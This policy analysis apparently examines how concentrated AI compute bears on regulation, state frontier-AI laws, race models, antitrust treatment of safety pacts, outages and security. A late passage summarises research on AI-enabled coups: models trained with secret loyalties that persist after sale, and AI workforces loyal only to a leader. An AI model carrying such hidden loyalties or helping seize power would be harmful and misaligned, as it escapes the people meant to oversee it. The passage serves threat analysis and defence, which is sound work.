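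Concentration makes oversight easier. Nvidia's and Google's chips together provide roughly four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so two designers could build a check into most future capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are also designing their own chips, which makes a rule for designers harder to apply. But TSMC still packages most of these chips and could number and report each one, whoever designed it. An American regulator would need Taiwan's help with that. Akimitsu notes that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated layers of the supply chain, because they are under foreign or state control, and that governments use export controls and industrial policy there instead.

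In-house use is again the hard case. Nvidia could lock a chip it sells, and the buyer would have to break the lock. Google writes the low-level software for its own TPUs, so it would control both the lock and the key on the machines it keeps. An outside body would have to hold the key, or inspect the machines often enough to notice tampering. Google could also lock the TPUs it sells to Anthropic, but that would give it a new means of foreclosure. A cap on links between chips would also be awkward, because Google designs TPUs to work in very large pods.

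Executive Order 14110 required any company with a cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second, and fast enough links between machines, to report its existence and location. That speed is about 50,000 H100e, or a little over two Ironwood pods. The requirement applied to companies that used their own clusters as well as those that rented them out, so it would have covered Google's in-house fleet. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

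A separate Commerce Department proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to domestic frontier developers. Even then, a rule about customers would not cover a company that supplies its own computing power, unless the rule counted in-house teams as customers.

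Proposals to check where chips are have mostly been meant to stop smuggling. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring them on exported chips. Neither was aimed at chips that stay in the United States, such as a Google TPU in Iowa. A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it, because Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips in data centres outside China in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

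### What three states require

Three US state laws instead put their duties on the developer, regardless of who owns the chips: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

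| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
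| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test includes affiliates, so Google could not avoid it by putting Gemini into a small subsidiary. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, protect their models from theft, and manage the dangers of using a model inside the company. All three laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. Developers also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If an incident threatens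 imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority.

The laws therefore cover all three developers in the comparison, provided the buyer of Nvidia chips has enough revenue. But they don't require a developer to give notice before a training run, report its chips and data centres, or have anyone outside the company confirm its count of operations. California's lawmakers seem to have recognised part of the problem, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it.

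Illinois goes furthest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the audits the most significant difference from the other two states. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with trade secrets and security details removed, and the state receives the redacted version.

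The audit checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a weak framework could pass. An auditor might look at compute records to judge whether the company tested every model it should have, but the Illinois Act doesn't require the auditor to count chips.

### Companies that know more than their regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Having only a few companies in an industry makes this easier in some ways. Officials who deal with five companies may hope to work for one of them later, and each company has so much at stake that it will pay for lobbying even if the others don't. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to gain political power, which then protects its market power. But officials can also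 get to know five companies much better than five hundred.

California and New York both dropped requirements from their AI safety bills before enacting them, though the bills' history doesn't show why. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law that the governor signed in September doesn't require audits. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept risk assessments of internal models out of public view, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final act dropped the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered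 the fines.

Companies may have asked for these changes, but lawmakers had other reasons to compromise. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. In Illinois, a developer's involvement is on record. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, lists Anthropic and the state's own emergency agency among those whose concerns led to amendments about who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Anthropic therefore helped to shape the rules for its own inspection, but the audits survived and the law was still the strictest of the three.

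The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million penalty equals roughly 16 minutes of revenue. The threat of bad publicity probably matters more.

Even an honest regulator can know too little, because it learns about a model's abilities mostly from the developer. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule for its summaries of internal risk, while New York and Illinois expect the state to agree to the schedule. Auditors will also be scarce. Illinois requires them to have experience with people who understand frontier safety, and many of those people have worked for the developers. The Illinois law bars firms from auditing clients in which they have a financial interest, and it requires audit reports to disclose individual auditors' conflicts.

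*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert from April 2026, describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. Large developers have to file a statement of who owns them and share the office's running costs. Because the office depends on fees from a handful of companies, it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. But the fees are compulsory, and a steady budget would let it hire engineers.

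### Reporting in-house fleets

A duty to report large fleets of chips would give governments some of the information that an outside cloud company would otherwise hold. Anyone with more than a set amount of compute would declare how many chips it had, where they were, and which large training runs it had done on them, whether or not it rented them out. The regulator could compare those figures with deliveries from Broadcom and Nvidia, and with electricity use. Heim and colleagues also suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and, perhaps in time, a licence for companies that run large amounts of compute.

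This bookkeeping would catch only big discrepancies. One per cent of Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 came to about 40,000 H100e, enough for almost two runs at the 10²⁶ threshold, and a clerical error could account for a gap that size. A hidden run of 10²⁸ operations would leave more than half the fleet unaccounted for. Fleet reports would therefore help detect the largest runs, but detecting smaller ones would take inspections or whistleblowers.

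California's protection for such a person is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. A data-centre engineer who noticed an undeclared training run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

New York may be able to act without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the wording looks broad enough to include chips and training runs, though a developer might challenge that reading in court. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but any widely used model would meet that test once it was released. The companies' strongest objection would be that a leaked fleet report would help competitors guess the size of a developer's next model. The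 state could exempt the reports from public-records requests, as it already does for summaries of internal risk.

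## Do fewer rivals take more care over safety?

Safety depends heavily on how careful a company wants to be, because most of what matters happens inside the company before any regulator hears of it. People who favor having only a few frontier developers expect a developer with one or two rivals to test its models more patiently than one with ten. Most formal models of AI races support this, with important exceptions, but there is little evidence from real companies.

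### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

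If two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and each extra win is worth *s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds a one-point risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = ½, so both teams choose that level of safety, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With *n* teams, *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams would choose 0.2, and a team with no rival would choose total safety.

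More knowledge makes this race more dangerous, because weaker teams take more risks when each team knows its own capability. In the two-team example, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/2. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third. If everyone's capability is public, the stronger team's safety level is limited by its lead, which also averages one-third. The table gives the chance of disaster for this example and for a milder race in which skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

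| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce race (μ = 1, *e* = 1), two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Fierce race, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Mild race (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5), two teams | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Mild race, five teams | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

In the mild race, five teams are safer than two if each knows only its own capability. Only teams that know they are weak skimp on safety, and the best of five is rarely weak. This exception probably doesn't describe frontier AI. Developers learn a lot about each other from public benchmarks, and the top rankings have changed several times since 2023, which suggests small leads. Those conditions are closer to the right-hand column, where extra teams always add risk.

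### Companies that can react to each other

The teams in that model choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only alarm them. Real companies watch each other for years, which changes the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, the chance of a disaster that harms both grows. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they always hold back, and in between either outcome can last. Holding back is harder to sustain if the firms hide new capabilities from each other.

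*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which two firms push the technology further when news of a rival's progress arrives late. If a firm can see its rival speed up, it can speed up too, and knowing this discourages the rival from doing so. Two developers can therefore restrain each other without a signed agreement, but only if each can see what the other is doing and both think the danger is serious.

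*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models the race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, developers choose how to divide their computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and customers. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all.

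| Developers | Compute spent on stronger models | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75 per cent and the 18 months as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. The ranking of the risks is therefore more informative than their levels.

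In Gan's model, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. This threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent, for three developers and 5 per cent for two. A common rule binding all three lowers it much further, to 0.25 per cent, because nobody gains a head start and each developer takes the whole danger into account.

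Gan also tries a version in which each extra developer adds its own risk instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Each developer may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and that beyond a certain number, firms race even though each expects to be worse off as a result. In a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

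Competition between two companies can lead them to release AI products too late as well as too early, compared with a joint plan. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that can release a product now or test it privately first. If testing is unreliable and the firms' technologies are alike, each may wait to learn from the other's release. The more familiar outcome, in which both release too early, becomes more likely when the first to market keeps more customers.

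People playing a simple race game behave much as the pessimistic models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players became more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices after accounting for their position in the race. If entrenchment produces a frontier with one comfortable leader and two desperate followers, that frontier might be more dangerous than its small number of companies suggests.

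### Customers as a check

However, Corrigan makes the general economic case that competing for customers pushes firms to improve quality. A bank whose AI agent deletes its files can switch supplier only if there is another one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) allows for this effect in its model and gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such a market, safety is part of performance, so a race improves both capability and safety.

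The argument works well for harms that buyers notice but is weak for harms to other people. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, its paying customers may never know, and some may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Liability could partly correct this. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm's release decision matches society's interest when the ratio of third-party harm to the firm's liability equals the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit.

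Suppose a model earns its developer $10 billion and gives customers $30 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. The developer should then bear a quarter of any damage, the same as its share of the total benefit. A smaller share would make it hasty, while a larger one would make it too cautious. With two firms, even the right liability may not prevent early release, because each still wants to be first. And no developer could pay a quarter of the damage from a catastrophe.

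### Does cheap compute buy caution?

Google pays about a fifth less for an hour on its own chip than Anthropic pays to rent one. Google could spend the difference on safety testing without falling behind, or on a bigger model.

Jensen and colleagues work out when cheaper compute makes a race safer. In their model, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the compute used for safety (exponent α) and fall with the system's capability (exponent θ). Capability rises with the compute used to increase it (exponent β). If a firm scales up both uses of compute by the same factor, safety improves only when α is greater than θβ. Nobody has good measurements of these exponents for frontier models.

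The effect on safety also depends on the size of Google's cost advantage. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, that Google uses its lower costs to buy 25 per cent more compute than a tenant gets for the same money, and that Google divides this compute as the tenant does. A 10 per cent risk of disaster then falls to about 9.5 per cent if θ is 0.5, and rises to about 10.5 per cent if θ is 1.5. A cost advantage of this size hardly affects safety unless Google also changes how it divides the compute.

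Jensen and colleagues find that the risk approaches zero if one company's compute becomes so cheap that its rivals can barely compete, because the company can then be careful and still win. Smaller discounts often increase the risk. Google's discount is one of these smaller ones, and Google has narrowed the gap further by selling TPUs to Anthropic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that extra resources make the race safer only when few firms are in it.

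Google's compute advantage equals about two months of growth at Anthropic's recent pace, so Google could stop for that long and still have as much compute as a tenant that carried on. Whether owners use the time that way depends on their habits, and there is a little evidence about this.

### How owners and renters score

The best-known independent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey gathered up to 3 June. The institute awards points on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The score for SpaceXAI, listed in the index under its old name,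 xAI, comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

| American developer | Score or rank | Compute in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Rents most of it |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Relies on partners' machines |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Google's own chips and data centres |
| Meta | Fourth of nine | Own data centres, some own chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 (F) | Own data centres, Nvidia's chips |

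Both renters finished above all three companies that own their machines, but with five companies this would happen by chance one time in ten. The pattern disappears when the companies are grouped by whether they design chips, because Google and Meta, which do, came third and fourth. The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, add little to the comparison because they work under different laws and, in some cases, without the newest American chips.

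Other explanations fit the scores at least as well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting more emphasis on safety, and would presumably have wanted the same at a company with its own chips. In half a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and SpaceXAI fell from fourth to seventh, though neither had changed its basic position on chips. The scores also depend more on policies and disclosure than on how models behave.

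A separate test of models' defences produced a similar ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up while those on Google's and SpaceXAI's did not. The four companies compete for many of the same customers, but this had not yet forced Google and SpaceXAI to match the other two. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another tracker, on which models that anyone can download did worst. A buyer may therefore learn more about a model's safety from whether anyone can download it than from whether its developer owns chips.

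The index's most useful finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The race models would lead one to expect this, and it happened at two renters and two owners alike. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing grades will embarrass companies enough to offset the commercial pressure, but the retreat took place while it was publishing them.

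### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic, a leading developer, has since slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time for security and alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

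Anthropic, the company that paused, rents most of its compute, and its delay was a little shorter than the two months that owning chips might allow. It had ample cash, and investors' money seems to have served it as well as cheap chips would have.

The six-week delay probably changed little for the world. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length. Gan's model, which predates the announcement, suggests that a single company's pause might lose so much of its effect because compute keeps accumulating while the developer waits, so the developer catches up quickly afterwards. Halving the research share for the whole race lengthens the race only from 18 months to 22.

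Competitors also largely carry on when one developer holds back. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The risk falls about four times as far when all three make the same cut. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm will slow the rest. Both models imply that restraint must be visible and last longer than six weeks to have much effect.

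### Testing a rival's models

Companies can also cooperate without slowing down. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published what they found. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees the benefit as catching dangerous behaviour that a developer's own tests miss. The main shortcoming, in Felstead's view, is that each company tested only models the other had already released, so any findings came too late to prevent the release.

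Such exchanges are easier to organise when there are few developers, since five companies form ten pairs and twenty form 190. But close rivals are also the least willing to hand over an unreleased model for testing, because the test would show a competitor what is coming. The same problem limits the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed in 2025 to share some safety information, but Felstead found few public details of how the sharing works.

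A broader agreement followed on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan calculates that audits could reduce risk, but that developers who feel safer race harder, which offsets part of the gain. In Gan's model, forcing every developer to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent. If the rule also limits speed, the risk falls to 4 per cent.

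### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports would usually survive the rule of reason. A joint pause is legally riskier, because companies that agree not to develop or release a product are restricting output. Alaga and Schuett, two AI governance researchers, proposed four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a safety test, and Felstead assesses each.

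| Way of pausing | What the developers do | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| By contract | All promise to pause when anyone's model fails | High, because courts may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each hires the same auditor and promises to pause when told of a failure anywhere | Uncertain, though an independent auditor helps the defence |
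| By law | All obey a legal requirement | None |

Anthropic's November delay belongs in the top row. OpenAI's charter comes closer to the second row. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-minded project is close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that stopping alone would be lawful, but assisting a competitor presumably needs the competitor's consent, so there may be an agreement.

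Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. Both have a point, and they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Cross-testing went ahead in 2025 without a waiver, which supports Altman, but a company's lawyers would want one before the company promised to pause alongside its rivals.

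On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers face a high bar because the Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that a complaint needs facts pointing to an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Executives who make similar speeches may just share an opinion. The claim would be stronger if several developers had announced matching delays in the same week, so the lawsuit could discourage the joint restraint that Gan's figures support.

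Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead notes, however, that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, and that enforcement priorities can change with the administration.

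Congress has relaxed antitrust law for some kinds of cooperation without waiving it entirely. A 1993 law requires courts to judge many joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can be liable for only the actual loss instead of triple damages. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a pause without an amendment. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models. An exemption limited to information about dangers would protect safety talks and leave price-fixing illegal. This would address much of the objection to a waiver, but it would not cover a joint pause.

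### A pact and a cartel

The conditions that help competitors keep a safety promise also help them keep prices up. In the standard textbook model of a cartel, *N* equal firms share a monopoly profit of 100 a year. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole 100 once, and a price war then leaves every firm with no profit. With two firms, each earns 50 a year by keeping to the agreement, so the cartel holds if each values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. With five firms, each earns only 20, and the cartel holds only if each values next year's profit at least 80 per cent as much. Firms in a smaller cartel have larger shares and can also watch each other more easily.

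A safety pact is harder to keep than a price agreement, however few its members, because the punishment may come too late. A price-cutter loses its advantage once the others cut their prices, but a developer that secretly trains a much stronger model may gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Felstead also describes how a safety pact could turn into a cartel. Developers might agree not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research, and American courts would condemn that agreement outright, whatever its motive. Meetings about unreleased models could also reveal launch dates and pricing plans.

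The law fits safety pacts awkwardly because it is most lenient towards agreements that leave many competitors out, while a safety pact works best when every competitor joins. The old guidelines, for example, offered a "safety zone" to partners with no more than 20 per cent of a market, or to research ventures that left at least three independent rivals. A pact among the leading American developers would still leave out Chinese developers, who could use any delay to catch up.

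An authority could tell a pause from a cartel partly by what happens to customers. Gan points out that a limit on research frees computing power to serve customers. If developers were pausing, they would train less but sell at least as much as before, at the same or lower prices. Rising prices or rationed service would suggest they were restricting output for profit.

Each developer would need to know that the others were keeping their word, and owning chips and clouds makes this easier to check. Google could check whether Anthropic, its cloud customer, had stopped large training runs on TPUs, while Anthropic would have to rely on an auditor or trust Google.

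## What fails, and who gains power, when few firms hold the compute?

A developer can lose compute through an accident as well as through a rival's decision. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, so if one design had a serious flaw, or one supplier refused to sell, Anthropic would still have the other two. But TSMC makes all three, and Tom's Hardware reports that it makes the chips of all five hyperscalers. If TSMC stopped production, or high-bandwidth memory ran short, all these chips would become scarce at the same time.

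### Outages

Backups can fail together when they share a design, as happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces an outage of about 14 and a half hours in the company's Northern Virginia region to the program that updates the network addresses of a widely used database. AWS ran three copies of the program in separate groups of data centres so that it could survive losing one. One copy became unusually slow and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer set. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no address, and none of the copies could repair the damage.

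Engineers found the fault within an hour and restored the address in under three hours. By then the system that starts new servers had a backlog it could not clear, and it did not work normally again until the afternoon. Servers that were already running stayed healthy. The three copies would have protected AWS from a power cut in one building, but they all contained the same mistake.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, and parts of Grok were down for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended at 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. SpaceXAI said its compute centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

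Anthropic was renting SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site, also in Memphis. One failed site may have taken down two competing models, but neither company has confirmed this. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault.

Microsoft's outage of 12 to 14 November was much larger. ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reports that users in more than 70 countries had trouble with Outlook, Teams and the Copilot assistant, and that a judge in Manchester sent a jury home. Microsoft blamed a fault in an earlier network capacity upgrade, which surfaced after a later change. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage lasted over 24 hours.

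*Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude also had problems with the connectors that let them read a customer's Microsoft files and mail. An office that had bought both assistants so that one could back up the other would have found both cut off from its email.

### One platform or three

Having several platforms can make a complete interruption in supply much less likely. Suppose there are three platforms, each consisting of a family of chips and the cloud that runs it. Each has a 5 per cent chance in any year of failing to deliver new machines for six months, perhaps because of a design flaw or a dispute. (Microsoft's Maia 200 was about six months late.) If the platforms fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

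Now suppose that one foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, supplies all three and has a 2 per cent chance of halting. The chance of getting no new machines becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125, which is about 2 per cent. All these percentages are invented.

| Developer's suppliers | Chance of getting no new machines | Chance of losing at least one platform |
|---|---|---|
| One platform, foundry never halts | 5% | 5% |
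| Three platforms, foundry never halts | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| One platform, foundry can halt | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Three platforms, one foundry | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Three platforms, two foundries | 0.15% | 17.7% |

Using three platforms that share a foundry, instead of one platform, cuts the risk of total loss from 6.9 to 2 per cent, but adding more platforms at that foundry would leave it at 2 per cent. Moving one of the three to a second foundry, as in the last row, cuts the risk by a further factor of 13. It would help less if both foundries were in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a blockade could stop them together. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing at 92 per cent.

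The right-hand column shows that something goes wrong more often when a developer uses a greater variety of platforms. To lose one platform in three without cutting its work, a developer would need 50% more compute than it normally uses, and few would pay for that. But Anthropic uses less than a third of its compute to serve customers, so it could probably keep serving them by pausing research, provided its software could move the work quickly to the remaining platforms.

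If TSMC halted production, developers could keep using the chips they already have, but the world's stock of compute would stop growing. Emberson estimated that this stock was doubling every seven months, so after a seven-month halt the world would have about half the compute it had expected. Ownership shares would also stay fixed, with Google holding around a quarter, while developers who rent compute waited for new machines. Cloud owners lose least by turning rivals away during a shortage, so an accident at one factory could do more to entrench the leaders than any deliberate refusal.

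Chip supply can also fail at the raw materials that foundries depend on. Akimitsu calculates that China produces about 99 per cent of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips in tiny amounts. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Designing a different chip would not have helped a company that needed the metal.

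### Guarding fewer sites

People who favour concentration for safety often cite the risk of theft. A company with three sites can afford better guards, stricter access controls and closer staff checks at each than a company with thirty. Belfield's proposal for a joint project of the United States and its allies would put the largest training runs in a few heavily secured facilities. Belfield cites a five-step security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. At level 3 a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and at level 5 it can withstand a leading state. In September 2024 no developer had reached level 3.

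Whether fewer sites are safer depends on what the attacker wants. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so every site that holds them is another chance to steal them. If ten sites each have a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent. A single site would be no worse even if theft there were nine times as likely as at each of the ten. That is a wide margin, although a determined state would concentrate its effort on the single site.

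By contrast, spreading compute across sites protects it from an attacker who wants to destroy it, because a single attack could destroy one site but is very unlikely to destroy ten. In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports structural damage, power cuts and water damage from putting out the fires. Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later, and customers had to move their work elsewhere, which they could do because AWS had other regions. A developer with its only training cluster in the Gulf would have had no other cluster to move to.

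A reasonable compromise is to keep model weights in few places and chips in many. This is awkward for the leading developers, because serving a model to customers around the world means copying its weights to wherever the chips are.

### Power without the usual checks

Heads of government and chief executives need many other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or leak. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. It warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, or that somebody inside a developer could train a model with a secret loyalty that would persist after governments and armies bought it. A small group might also keep for itself models that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or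 weapons design.

The size of an AI workforce depends on how many chips are available to run it. Someone with a stolen model and a few hundred GPUs could run far fewer AI workers than a company with several million chips. Google comes closest to having everything a company would need to gain power this way, since it designs chips, owns the largest fleet of them, runs a cloud and trains a leading model.

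This is a forecast of something no one has tried. A company acting alone would also be vulnerable, because its data centres depend on electricity, spare parts and staff that a government could cut off within hours. The danger looks greater if a head of government works through the company, since the people who would normally cut off the power would then take orders from that leader. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several independent bodies. Such sharing is hard to reconcile with a frontier held by one or two firms.

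### Should there be one project?

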